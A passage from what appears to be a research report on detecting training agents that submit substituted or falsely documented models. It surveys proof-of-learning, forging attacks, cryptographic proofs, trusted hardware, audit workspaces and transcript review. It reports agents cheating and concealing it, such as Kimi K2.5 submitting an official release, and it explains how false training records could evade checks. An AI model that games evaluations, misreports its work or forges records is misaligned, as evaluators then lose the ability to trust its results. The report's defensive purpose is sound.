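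This works only if nobody has disguised the swap, for example by adding false checkpoints that make the jump look gradual. Large changes can also have innocent causes, such as the agent raising the learning rate, going back to an earlier checkpoint, or averaging several of its own checkpoints. Agents in PostTrainBench-style runs start training almost four times on average, so an honest agent's trace will often have branches. The trace should therefore record the parent of every checkpoint, so that the evaluator doesn't mistake a fresh start for a jump. If the agent averaged some checkpoints, the evaluator can recalculate the average directly.

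Other faults don't cause large changes. Xia and colleagues ranked the steps of a run by how unusual their loss and update size were, then concentrated their checks on the top 15%. In three runs with five faults each, this group contained nine of the 15 steps in which they had quadrupled the learning rate, but only one of the 15 in which they had skipped the update. The ranking reduced the time for a complete audit by 49% and 67% in two tests with raised learning rates, but increased it by 38% in a test with skipped updates, because the verifier mostly checked the wrong steps. It makes sense to check the largest changes first and then some random segments, so that an agent can't predict which parts of its trace will go unchecked.

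### Re-running the whole job

For a job of this size, the evaluator can repeat all 100 segments rather than a sample. This takes at most ten hours on one processor, and usually less, because agents also spend time writing code and testing their models. The evaluator only needs to repeat the branch that led to the submission. Each segment starts from its own checkpoint, so several machines can share the work and rounding errors don't build up from one segment to the next.

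Repeating all 84 of an agent's runs in PostTrainBench would take at most 840 processor-hours, or less than five days on a machine with eight processors. *Athanor* used more than 3,300 processor-hours for a single result, so repeating only a sample of the work would be more attractive there. For large training runs, sampling is the only option. Donaghy and colleagues' model is tiny by current standards, but training it occupied 48 processors for almost 28 days. Repeating that work on one such processor would take more than three and a half years, so they rely on many volunteers who each check a few steps.

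A complete re-run can only be as accurate as the trace. If the agent generated training examples by querying another model, the evaluator needs the generated text, because the same queries may give different answers next time. For the same reason, the evaluator needs any outputs that a model produced for its own reinforcement learning.

An honest agent can fail for similar reasons. It might forget to save the optimizer's running averages, resume after a crash with the data in a different order, or install a new version of the training software halfway through. Any of these would keep a re-run from reproducing the saved checkpoint, even though the agent did all the training. The weights would usually still change by an ordinary amount over the affected segment, unlike in an undisguised swap. A mismatch with an ordinary weight change is therefore a reason to check the agent's logs before treating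 it as substitution.

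## Could a false training record pass inspection?

An agent that submits someone else's model could also submit a training trace invented to pass the checks. An honest agent can also fail a re-run because of a missing file or a new software version, but that error is less serious than accepting a false trace.

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to make this too expensive to be worthwhile. If *C*ₜ is the cost of training a model honestly and *C*ₐ is the cost of producing a false record of that training, their security claim is that on average

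*C*ₜ ≤ *C*ₐ.

The claim relies on training being hard to run backwards. To forge a record from the finished weights, a cheater would need to find earlier weights from which real training steps lead to them. According to Jia and colleagues' analysis, this takes at least as much work as training forwards. They assume the cheater knows the final weights, the training data and the settings, but not the random choices made during training, such as which examples went into which batch.

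If forging a training record took at least as much computation as the training itself, that would protect an evaluator of training agents. An agent in PostTrainBench has ten hours on one processor, and the post-training behind an official release very probably took far more than that, so the agent would not have enough computation to forge a record of it.

### Four kinds of false record

Jia and colleagues distinguish false records by what the cheat is trying to produce.

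| Kind | Aim | Value to an agent holding a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Same record | Recreate the original trainer's record exactly | Low, unless the developer published everything |
| Different valid record | Find other real training steps that end at the same weights | High, if the agent could find them |
| Record with an invalid step | Pass inspection although part of the training never happened | High |
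| Record for a similar model | Produce a valid record for a modified version that performs equally well | High, since the agent can submit the modified version |

A record made up entirely of real training steps from the assigned base is hard to call false. If an agent trained the base on the official release's outputs until the two models performed alike, its record would be accurate, and the evaluator would only have to decide whether the rules allowed that data. In a model substitution, no real training leads from the assigned base to the other team's weights, so the agent can pass only if the inspection accepts at least one invalid step. This makes records with invalid steps the most important kind of false record here.

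### Replies to the first attacks

Studies from 2021 and 2022, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* by Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), showed how to forge training records that pass the original proof-of-learning checks, using less computation than training takes.

Zhao and colleagues blame the scheme's tolerance for hardware noise. They also warn that cheaters can design around any fixed rule for picking out suspicious segments.

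Choi and colleagues responded by restricting how the trainer can arrange its data. They want to make it infeasible to find a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same weights. The trainer therefore has to calculate its random seed as

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *H*(*dₙ*), *r*),

where *H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *dₙ* are the training examples, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks so that it can repeat an experiment with another seed. The seed determines the order of the examples. To invent an example that moves the weights in a useful direction at a certain step, a cheat would need to know the weights at that step. Those depend on the order, which nobody knows until every example is final.

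The trainer can choose from about 4.3 billion orders by varying *r*, a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange even 20 examples. An agent that changes its data partway through training can calculate a new seed for each dataset.

A false record could also contain checkpoints that no training produced. Choi and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 by inserting invented checkpoints into a record. The model's loss on held-out text did not reveal them, but the memory test did, because they had not memorized the data listed for them.

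Choi and colleagues say their checks handle all the scalable attacks published at the time, but they list several remaining weaknesses, including combinations of attacks, small changes to the weights and misreported settings. Replacing a whole model is a large change, so combined attacks are probably the bigger concern for an evaluator of training agents.

### Making cheating a bad bet

Zhao and colleagues use random checks to aim for what they call incentive security, where a trainer can't earn more by cheating than by working honestly. Their scheme assigns a random seed to each stage of training, so the verifier needs to allow only for very small rounding differences. The share of the work that verifiers repeat shrinks as training gets longer. It is proportional to (log *E*)/*E* for *E* passes through the data, or to 1/*E* if the trainer puts down a deposit about as large as its reward.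 The scheme's rewards for verifiers also discourage them from approving work they haven't checked.

Zhao and colleagues explicitly consider a trainer that submits a model trained by others, or one based on it, and claims the work. But their guarantee concerns saved computing costs, and an agent in a benchmark cheats for a better score. Let *h* be the agent's honest score, *s* its score with a substituted model, *b* its score if the evaluator catches it, and *p* the chance of that. An agent that simply maximizes its expected score gains from substitution if

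*p* < (*s* − *h*) / (*s* − *b*).

On PostTrainBench, the best agent scores 27.9% and the official releases score 51.1%. At those scores, the evaluator would have to catch at least 45% of substitutions to remove the incentive, even if *b* were zero. If the agent's training has failed and *h* is no higher than *b*, the agent gains from substitution whenever there is any chance of escaping detection. A deposit has no obvious equivalent for an agent, although METR's threat of disqualification made o3 cheat less often.

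*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also combines deposits with random audits, for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. The customer publishes the starting checkpoint, the dataset and the settings in advance. After the provider has trained the model and committed to its record, a random draw decides which intervals a committee will re-run.

The committee compares gradients, the changes computed from each batch, because later operations can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. It also checks how the differences are spread across the gradient's entries, since a single overall distance can hide a large deviation in a few of them. To decide how much difference to allow, Su and colleagues measured honest training on ten kinds of graphics processor.

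None of the attacks tested on language, image or diffusion models got past this check. The most sophisticated attack defeated the schemes from Jia and colleagues and from Choi and colleagues in at least one setting each. With fixed training settings, the check rejected honest work less than 0.5% of the time. Reusing the same limits for other datasets or processors gave a false rejection rate of at most 1.1%. The system added 14.3% to the computation.

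The attacks included skipped batches, outdated updates, lower precision, altered data and targeted manipulation of the model's behavior, but not the replacement of a whole model. The scheme requires an honest majority on the committee, an honest calibration and a provider that responds to financial incentives. It doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer's saved state.

### Forged training data

In data forging, the checkpoints are real, but the trainer replaces some of the recorded examples with others that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way. The trainer then blames the remaining difference on hardware noise. This could help an agent hide that it had trained on test questions or on the outputs of a teacher model it was forbidden to use, but it wouldn't help the agent pass off another team's model as its own.

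Earlier researchers had argued that forged steps were indistinguishable from noise. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues tested this claim in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). They trained four small models, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, and recomputed each training step ten times to measure the noise. Then they ran published forging methods on the same records.

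When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the error in two common number formats, float32 and float16, was at least 10,000 times the largest hardware noise. In bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format popular for training language models, the error was still about 100 times the noise. A verifier who had measured the noise would have caught all of these forgeries.

Replacing a single example was harder to detect. In bfloat16, with batches of 100, the error was sometimes no larger than the noise. In other settings, it ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the noise, depending on the example and the stage of training. If the model already predicted an example well, it hardly changed the weights, so replacing it left little trace. An agent that hid a few test questions among thousands of legitimate examples would also be harder to detect.

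A verifier can also easily choose the wrong threshold. In one of Suliman and colleagues' examples, the verifier measures noise of 10⁻⁸ on its own RTX 4090 graphics card and uses that as the limit. A genuine record from a Tesla V100 could differ by 10⁻⁶ and so fail.

On matching hardware with deterministic settings, the noise was zero, as it was in *ReplayAudit*. A forged batch would have to produce the same update to pass a verifier who demands an exact match. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding such a batch made of valid training examples may be computationally infeasible even for very simple models, but they haven't proved it.

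### Cryptographic proofs of each step

Re-running a training step requires the weights, the data and suitable hardware. A cryptographic proof lets someone without any of these check that the trainer calculated the step correctly.

The trainer first publishes commitments, short fingerprints that prevent it from changing the weights, the data or the intermediate results later. It then expresses the calculation as equations between polynomials, which the verifier tests at random points. If an equation is false, its two sides are different polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. The proofs discussed below draw their points from about 2²⁵⁴ possibilities, so a false equation has almost no chance of passing the test.

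Matrix multiplications consist of long sums. A procedure called sumcheck reduces checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds of questions, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. Exponentials and similar functions don't fit this form, so the trainer instead proves that each input-output pair it used appears in a public table. A zero-knowledge proof covers both kinds of computation without revealing the weights or the data.

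*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose system is now called VeriLoRA, proved complete LoRA steps, including the prediction, gradient calculation and update, for six models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Each step took two to four minutes to prove with just one training example in each batch. Creating the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, though a trainer can reuse the part that covers the fixed base weights. The method applies LoRA to only one of the matrices in each attention block, so it would not cover most of the training that agents do.

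Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, estimate that proving a training step takes about 1,000 times as much computation as running it. In their test, proving a step on 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-weight model took 327 seconds. The original paper by Liao and colleagues reports that checking a proof takes less than four seconds, but Xia and colleagues found that it took 14% to 31% of the proving time, which would be at least 46 seconds for a 327-second proof.

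Faster systems are appearing. Xia and colleagues list one, VFT, that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four processors and can combine the proofs for a whole run into one certificate. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. Xia and colleagues found no reported model size for VFT, so it is hard to compare with VeriLoRA.

The systems that Xia and colleagues measured also convert the model to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers first. If an agent trained its model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, a proof of the converted calculation would not exactly match the model's final weights.

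Liang and colleagues also describe proofs of a finished model's performance, which take less computation. The auditor chooses the test text after the trainer has committed to the weights, so the trainer can't adapt the model to it. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds at 13 billion, regardless of how long training had lasted.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

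A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read or alter. When software starts there, the hardware measures it and signs the result. The signature traces back to the manufacturer, so an evaluator elsewhere can check which software started.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends this protection to graphics processors. The graphics processor starts in a confidential mode and exchanges encrypted data with the main processor. It releases the session keys only after the signatures are verified.

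The signature covers the software loaded at launch. A training agent writes most of its code after that, so the signature alone would be little evidence of how the model was trained. To cover the training, the signed software would have to include a fixed training program that runs on the agent's data and settings. That program would also hash the starting weights, the data and the trained model, and sign the hashes.

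The protection itself may add little overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports under 7% for running a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Those figures are for answering queries, and the overhead for training could be different.

Trusted graphics processors are still new, so some designs need only a trusted main processor. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system for privacy-preserving training in which the trusted processor keeps the model's weights, the optimizer's state and the source of randomness. An ordinary graphics processor calculates the gradients, and the trusted processor recalculates a random sample of them. An agent couldn't swap in another model between steps because it couldn't access the protected weights.

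Liu and Sharma rely on protected software instead. Their system records every update in a signed chain, with a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. It re-runs a random selection of these updates. To save time, it fingerprints a smaller version of each weight matrix *W*, the product *WQ*, where *Q* is a fixed matrix with far fewer columns than rows. A change *D* to the weights goes unnoticed only if *DQ* = 0. If *Q* has *m* columns, this almost certainly requires altering more than *m* entries in every row that *D* changes. For example, if each row of *W* has 4,096 entries and *Q* has 41 columns, a cheat would have to alter at least 42 entries in a row, in exactly the right proportions.

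For a model with 2 billion weights, the system slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19 and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. If someone replaced the model between two updates, the fingerprints would no longer match. The system would presumably detect a replacement disguised as a single update only if it happened to re-run that update.

The table compares these approaches. The costs come from different models and machines.

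| Approach | Largest model tested | Reported cost | What the evaluator has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record of every update | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | That the trainer can't forge or alter the protected software |
| Cryptographic proof of each LoRA step | 13 billion weights | About 1,000 times the plain step | Standard cryptographic assumptions |
| Proof of the final model's performance | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds per test for the main operations | The same assumptions, with no evidence about training |
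| Trusted graphics processor | 70 billion weights, queries only | Under 7% at 8 billion weights, close to zero at 70 billion | The manufacturer and the hardware's protection |

The last of these assumptions is weak. Su and colleagues cite recent research in which AI workloads inside trusted hardware could still be attacked through the processor's internal design or the host machine.

An evaluator can repeat a ten-hour run, so the stronger methods are more useful to outsiders, such as readers of a published result who can't see the data.

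### What a perfect proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof shows only that a particular program, run on given data and starting weights, produced a given result. As with an ordinary trace, the evaluator still has to confirm that training started from the assigned base. Jia and colleagues warn that even when a model is supposedly trained from scratch, a cheat could claim that its random starting weights happened to match the true owner's final weights.

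Liao and colleagues' proofs hide the base weights, so the evaluator would itself have to make the commitment to the assigned base and accept only proofs that use that commitment. It could then add the proved LoRA update to the base and check that the result equals the finished model.

The data needs a separate check. A commitment shows that the agent didn't change its data after committing to it, but the data could still include test questions or the official release's outputs. With Liu and Sharma's record, an evaluator could search for every question in a benchmark. This search would miss reworded questions because their hashes would be different, so finding them would require reading the data.

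The training program also needs checking, because agents usually write their own. A proof that the code ran correctly doesn't rule out that it also loaded weights from elsewhere. Jia and colleagues require the algorithms in a record to come from an accepted list or to have proofs of their own. That would heavily restrict agents in a benchmark meant to test whether they can devise good training methods. An evaluator who wants to leave them that freedom will have to read the code behind each proof.

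## What does a controlled workspace add?

Most of a training trace comes from the agent itself. The agent writes the training script and the script writes the log, so a logged drop in loss can be false even though it looks like machine output. An evaluator who controls the machine can also collect records that the agent does not write, such as a list of downloads kept on a separate computer.

In a transcript, the surrounding software records the agent's commands and the computer's replies, while the agent writes the explanations in between. Kimi K2.5 wrote in its script that it was submitting the instruct model. It could have left that out, but it couldn't have removed the download from a log that the evaluator kept elsewhere.

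Better-organised records also seem to help auditors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research agent that saves checkpoints and keeps a structured record of where its results come from. The researchers altered 25 claims to inflate results, then asked AI auditors to find them. The auditors were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's records than with the ordinary traces of two other systems. In one of those traces, all three auditors missed that the final report had dropped a warning about reusing validation data. However, DiscoveryAgent had its own audit agent, so the format of the records may not explain the whole difference.

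### Fixed operations and a checkpoint graph

The most developed workspace for training agents is Experiment OS, which Du and colleagues describe in *RSI-Master*. An agent uses a fixed set of operations to register data, submit experiments and collect results. Each request must state the type of operation, its inputs and the records it will produce. When an agent registers a dataset, the workspace stores a hash of it. The agent also has 22 tools for finding datasets, web pages, code and papers, none of which is meant for fetching model weights.

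Every experiment becomes an entry of the form

*z* = (input checkpoint, action, output checkpoint, evidence),

with a link to any earlier experiment whose output it continued from. The action includes the data and the settings, and the evidence includes scores and reviewers' findings. Agents can add entries and update the evidence, but the store is append-only, so nothing disappears from it. At the end of the run, the system returns the best-scoring checkpoint among those not flagged for a violation.

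If a controlled workspace records each checkpoint's parent, an evaluator can trace an honest submission back to the assigned base model. A checkpoint from outside would have no recorded parent, so the evaluator could reject it without finding out whose model it was. Weight comparisons can't do this when the donor is missing from the list of candidates. The records still need checking. If the workspace hashes each checkpoint when a job saves it and again when the next job loads it, nobody can swap the file in between unnoticed.

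Du and colleagues' audit rules cover twelve kinds of violation. One of them, weight provenance, applies when an agent changes the designated starting weights, the training lineage or the make-up of the final weights. Before ruling on it, the auditor needs the complete chain of parent checkpoints, the training commands, any merge scripts and the model paths, with weight hashes where necessary. Continuing from a checkpoint of the same run is not by itself a violation, nor is a format conversion that preserves every tensor.

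The auditor also has to record how thorough the search was. If a partial search finds nothing, the run still doesn't count as clean under the rules. Attempts that the workspace blocked go in a separate column.

### What the cheating rates count

Du and colleagues compared agents with and without the workspace on PostTrainBench's seven tasks. Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base and lasted up to 12 hours. Claude Code and Codex are the software that ran the agent, and the underlying model was Kimi-K3 in every row.

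| Agent software | Workspace | Experiments with a violation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | 8.2% | 43.7 |
| Claude Code | Yes | 4.7% | 51.3 |
| Codex | No | 32.9% | 43.3 |
| Codex | Yes | 10.5% | 43.5 |
| RSI-Master (full system) | Yes | 0.0% | 54.5 |

The rate is the share of submitted experiments with at least one violation of any of the twelve kinds, so it can't show how much the workspace reduced model substitution. Across the five agent systems that Du and colleagues audited, changes to the evaluation were the most common violation, followed by improper data sources and access to test sets. One system, DataMaster, had a notable number of weight-provenance violations, but that category also covers agents that average their own checkpoints.

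The rate also depends on how many experiments an agent submits. Five violations in 61 experiments would be 8.2%, and the same five in 106 would be 4.7%, so an agent could lower its rate by splitting its work into smaller experiments, without behaving any better. Better records might raise the rate by exposing violations that auditors would otherwise miss. The 0.0% may not mean that the true rate is zero, since finding no violations in 100 experiments would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

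Claude Code and Codex still broke rules inside the workspace, so the workspace alone does not explain the zero. The full system also has reviewer agents that check other agents' conclusions against the stored records, including the history of each checkpoint. Du and colleagues tested versions without the workspace and without the reviewers but compared only their scores, so it is unclear which part prevented the cheating.

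Du and colleagues also built the system, wrote the audit rules and carried out the audit. An agent running GPT-6 examined the records. Human experts rechecked every violation it reported but, as in CoEvoBench, would not have seen any it missed. The team has not yet published figures on how often the agent and the experts agreed. The drop for Codex is large enough to take seriously, but the evidence would be much stronger if another team reproduced it.

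Adding the controlled workspace barely changed Codex's average score, but it lowered the programming score from 65.2% to 40.2% and raised the creative-writing score from 21.4% to 69.5%. The new creative-writing score is far above the full system's, so an auditor with time to check only one run might reasonably choose that one. The workspace's checkpoint chain should make the check quick.

### Freezing the submission

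*MMPostTrainBench* separates the agent's work from the final test. When the run ends, the system freezes the submitted model's weights, its configuration and the software needed to load it, then passes them to a verifier in a separate container. The verifier runs the submission and the assigned model on the same hidden test questions. The agent can't change the model after submitting it or alter the scoring program. Anyone who later examines the frozen files knows they produced the reported score.

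Freezing does not show how the weights got into the workspace. The benchmark's audit flagged ten of 48 runs, but its four categories cover training data, unauthorised access, the use of data splits and the misuse of evaluation information. None covers the origin of the weights, even though the verifier has everything it needs to compare them with known models.

Part of the reason may be that agents in this benchmark have less to gain from substitution. They start from Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct, a finished release, and just over half of the average results were worse than that model's. The benchmark's designers also built a research framework that returns the starting model if no candidate beats it. With that framework, one agent's scores on three of four tasks were identical to the starting model's. An agent that returns the assigned model unchanged hasn't substituted another model, so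 the hashes will match, but it hasn't trained the model it submits.

### Checking that computation happened

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gives agents the code from five published papers, with each paper's own method removed, and asks them to beat the remaining baselines. After a run, a GPT-5 inspector examines the logs, file changes and commit history. It first reads the task to learn what a legitimate result would look like. Then it checks whether any computation took place by looking for training logs with realistic progress, checkpoints of plausible sizes and dates, and signs that a run crashed before producing its supposed result. Finally, it compares the agent's claims with the evidence and looks for altered grading scripts.

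This order works well for detecting model substitution. A 3.4-gigabyte checkpoint that appears within a minute, with no training log before it, needs explaining even if the accompanying script looks reasonable.

The inspector marked 11 real runs as suspicious, and human reviewers confirmed cheating in all 11. In some, the agent had copied finished results from another run. A training agent could copy a leftover checkpoint in the same way, so the evaluator should empty shared folders and caches before each run.

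An inspection cost $0.59 on average, but most runs still needed human review. Of 17 runs by Claude Code and Codex, the inspector passed three and referred the other 14. Garikaparthi and colleagues warn that it may also have missed some cheating. The agents had administrator rights on their machines, so they could have edited the logs and file dates that the inspector relied on.

### Reviewing transcripts

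The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had too many transcripts to read by hand. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three language models review each transcript. The models receive a list of known ways to cheat, examples of what does and doesn't count, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and points to the relevant messages. In the published results, CAISI counted transcripts with an average confidence of at least 5.

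Hamin and Edelman of CAISI report that cheating produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of transcripts from Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and 4.8% of those from an internal test on exploiting software flaws. In one case CAISI describes, GPT-5 used an ordinary download command to fetch a published answer. An agent that downloaded a finished model would normally leave a similar command in its transcript.

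CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with overzealous reviewers, for example by having them flag every internet search, and then reducing the false positives. CAISI's reviewers became more reliable when they knew the intended solution, and clearer task rules also cut false positives. Training a model has no single intended solution, but the evaluator could give reviewers the exact names of the assigned base model, the official instruct release and any permitted teachers, and ask them to flag every other model the agent loads. That would probably prevent some mistakes, since names like Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base are easy to confuse.

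A plain text search can do part of this work. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026), agents repaired faulty vision models by editing their weights. After each round, the researchers searched the transcripts and scripts for network access, pretrained or cached weights, and file paths outside the agent's folder. Under the researchers' direction, an AI coding assistant read every match and logged a verdict before looking at the round's scores, so a good score couldn't influence the verdict. No run had used the network or the reference weights. Six runs were flagged or unclear, and two of those had written temporary files outside their folders only because the test software had directed them there.

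Transcript review works less well if it relies on what agents say about themselves. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it in cybersecurity tasks. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time. Commands and the computer's output are therefore better evidence than agents' explanations. Even so, AISI treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds. AISI has also written joint guidance with CAISI and other evaluators on building and testing transcript review tools, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

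### Download logs, blocked sites and processor records

A download log is easy to keep. The Qwen3-1.7B weights take up about 3.4 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so the transfer would be hard to miss. But agents also download gigabytes of training data from Hugging Face, and when connections are encrypted, an ordinary network log shows the site but not the file. To identify the file, the evaluator would have to route downloads through its own server, which could record each file's name and hash and compare the hashes with those of known models.

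Network records have already exposed misbehaviour that evaluators weren't looking for. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems in July 2026. An investigation found that agents in a routine cybersecurity test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Known checkpoints are hard to block. To hide five papers from their agents, Garikaparthi and colleagues had to block 160 web addresses, including 57 on arXiv and 31 on mirror sites and archives. Popular models also exist in many copies, including renamed and quantized ones, and a blocklist would have to include them all. The alternative is to allow only approved sites. CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline, and in its cybersecurity tests it permits only software installation and a short list of sites. Installing software was the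 most common reason its agents went online, so the restrictions have little effect on the cybersecurity tests.

Records of processor use can show whether the machine did enough work for the training the agent describes. Full fine-tuning takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, so training 1.7 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second and would need at least 17 minutes. A record of only two minutes of activity on an H100 would therefore contradict an agent's claim to have done this training.

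Hours of processor activity would prove much less. Kimi K2.5 tried several times to train its model before giving up, so its processor would have shown activity too. The evaluator has to match the submitted checkpoint to a particular job and check that the job wrote the file at the time recorded in the log.

### Re-running the script from a clean base

The evaluator can also rerun the submitted training script on a fresh machine that has no internet connection and contains only the assigned base model and the recorded data. Unlike a segment-by-segment check of a training trace, this doesn't require saved checkpoints. A script that downloads the official release or loads it from a hidden folder will fail. A script written only to disguise a copied model will probably produce a much weaker model than the one submitted.

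Re-running the final script takes up to ten hours of processor time per run, and evaluators also have to deal with scripts that fail even though the agent did not cheat. Agents usually train several times and edit their code as they go, so the final script may start from a checkpoint that an earlier version produced. AI research systems often lack the records needed to reproduce a run. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous Research Agents* that code was available for 83% of the 24 systems they examined, but the necessary random seeds or execution traces were available for only 38%. An evaluator who plans to re-run scripts should therefore tell agents at the start that the final script has to work on a clean machine.

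Without the original seeds and settings, the new model's weights won't exactly match the submitted model's, so the evaluator has to decide how large a difference in score is acceptable. On a test as small as AIME 2025, two models that each solve 20% on average can easily score ten points apart. The comparison is more informative on larger tests, or if the evaluator also compares the two weight differences.

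### Base models with a secret mark

The evaluator could put a secret mark in the base model before giving it to the agent. A model that the agent trained from this base should keep the mark. The official release wouldn't have it, because its developer trained it from the unmarked base. Other teams' models, including private ones, wouldn't have it either. If every run had its own mark, the evaluator could also detect a checkpoint copied from another run.

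Developers already use such marks to prove ownership of their models. In *SAME*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct to understand a secret second embedding table as well as its own. Anyone with the secret table can ask questions in it and check the answers. After ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews, the model still gave the expected secret response every time. Its accuracy on the reviews was 95.1%, against 95.3% for an unmarked model. In a more flexible check, which used the secret embeddings to ask new questions about the reviews, the model got 68% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

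Other marks have survived moderate fine-tuning, but not all of them:

- *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) fine-tuned ten marked copies of each model for three passes over a public dataset. Nearly all the copies with 3 or 7 billion weights kept the mark, and models with half a billion were slightly less reliable.
- *SLIM* (2026) trained marked models on 200,000 further text sequences. The marks remained detectable, although LoRA weakened them more than full fine-tuning did.
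- Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ForgetMark*, marked models by training them to avoid their usual answers to secret prompts. That mark also survived moderate further training.
- *PREE* (2025) found that two older kinds of mark almost vanished after LoRA training on large instruction datasets, while its own stayed above 50%.

The last result is a concern here because training agents routinely use LoRA and instruction datasets. Losing the mark is also a worse error here than in an ownership dispute, because it would lead an evaluator to wrongly accuse an honest agent, whereas a developer would fail to catch a copier. Even if only 2% of honest runs lost the mark, the 84 runs of one agent in PostTrainBench would produce about two false positives.

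No published experiment appears to have given marked base models to training agents, and doing so would raise some practical problems. Song and colleagues' method trains the model on ordinary instructions and answers while adding the mark, so a base model marked this way would already have some of the post-training the agent is supposed to do. An honest agent might also download the public copy of its assigned base model instead of using the supplied files, in which case its submission would lack the mark.

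An evaluator who has the weights could use a simpler mark that involves no training. Suppose it adds a small random pattern *M* to the base model *B* and later calculates

*m* = ((*S* − *B*) · *M*) / |*M*|²

for the submission *S*. Training has no reason to move the weights along a random direction, so an honest submission should give a value close to 1. The official release should give a value close to 0, and a merge with 20% official weights about 0.8. A mark that depends on secret questions might survive such a merge and make it look honest. The random pattern would have to be large enough to survive rounding, and it wouldn't be secret from an agent that compared its base model with the public one. This is a calculation that still needs testing on real runs.

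### Where a controlled workspace remains weak

A log is only useful if the agent can't change it. Du and colleagues measured ordinary runs and did not test deliberate attempts to break into the append-only store. Tampering would be harder if the workspace sent each new record to another machine immediately, and trusted hardware could protect the logging program itself. But an agent that finds a flaw in the surrounding system could still interfere with what the program records.

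Agents may also use computers that the evaluator doesn't control. In one AISI test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation system. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. A training agent might train a model on a rented machine and bring it back. It would have trained the model itself, but with more computing power than the rules allowed. The download log alone might not show whether the agent did this or took another team's model. A strict checkpoint graph would reject both models, because neither has a recorded parent inside the workspace. It would also reject an honest model whose record was lost in a crash.

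Cutting off the internet would close most of these routes, but PostTrainBench gives agents open access partly to see whether they can find good data and methods themselves. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, mentions research in which blocking the site that hosted many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%. Some of that drop presumably came from losing answers they could look up, so the figure doesn't show how much legitimate help they lost. An evaluator could instead offer a large local copy of public datasets and software, with the finished models removed. The benchmark would then test how well agents used that collection, but no longer whether they could find something better outside it.

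## How sure can a checker be before calling a submission substituted?

A test's false positive rate is the share of honest submissions that it flags. An evaluator looking at a flagged submission needs to know the chance that it was substituted, which also depends on how common substitution is.

### When most alarms are false

As an illustration, suppose that one run in 300 is a substitution, and that a test catches 95% of substitutions and flags 1% of honest runs. Among 30,000 runs, 100 are substitutions and 29,900 are honest. The test flags 95 of the substitutions and 299 of the honest runs, so only 95 of its 394 flags, or about 24%, are correct. In general,

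P(substitution | flag) = *cπ* / (*cπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)),

where *π* is the share of runs that are substitutions, *c* is the share of substitutions that the test catches, and *f* is its false positive rate.

Catching more substitutions would hardly raise the share of flags that are correct. Even if the test caught all 100, that share would be only 25%. Lowering the false positive rate helps far more, but for 95% of flags to be correct, the test could flag only about one honest submission in 6,000. Such a low rate is hard to establish by experiment, because it would take about 18,000 honest submissions without a single flag. A test that flags none of 300 honest submissions could still have a false positive rate of 1%. The largest sets of unrelated pairs in the studies of weight fingerprints contain 100 to 700 pairs, and none of them consists of submissions from training agents.

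The one-in-300 rate is invented, and the true rate probably varies between runs. For example, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official release after its own training had failed. If one in 30 runs with repeated failures ended in substitution, the same flag on such a run would be correct 77% of the time.

How sure the evaluator needs to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a false accusation does harm *F* and a missed substitution does harm *M*, accusing does less expected harm than not accusing only when the chance of substitution exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). An evaluator who considers a false accusation 19 times worse than a miss needs to be 95% sure. Ordering a closer look does much less harm than making a false accusation, so a flag that is correct 24% of the time can justify it.

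### When a second test helps

A second test can greatly improve the odds if it makes its mistakes on different runs. The table adds a second test with the same error rates to the example, and an evaluator calls a run suspicious only if both tests flag it.

| Relation between the tests | Substitutions flagged | Honest runs flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 95 | 299 | 24% |
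| Independent errors | 90 | 3 | 97% |
| Second test also flags half of the first test's false positives | 90 | 150 | 38% |
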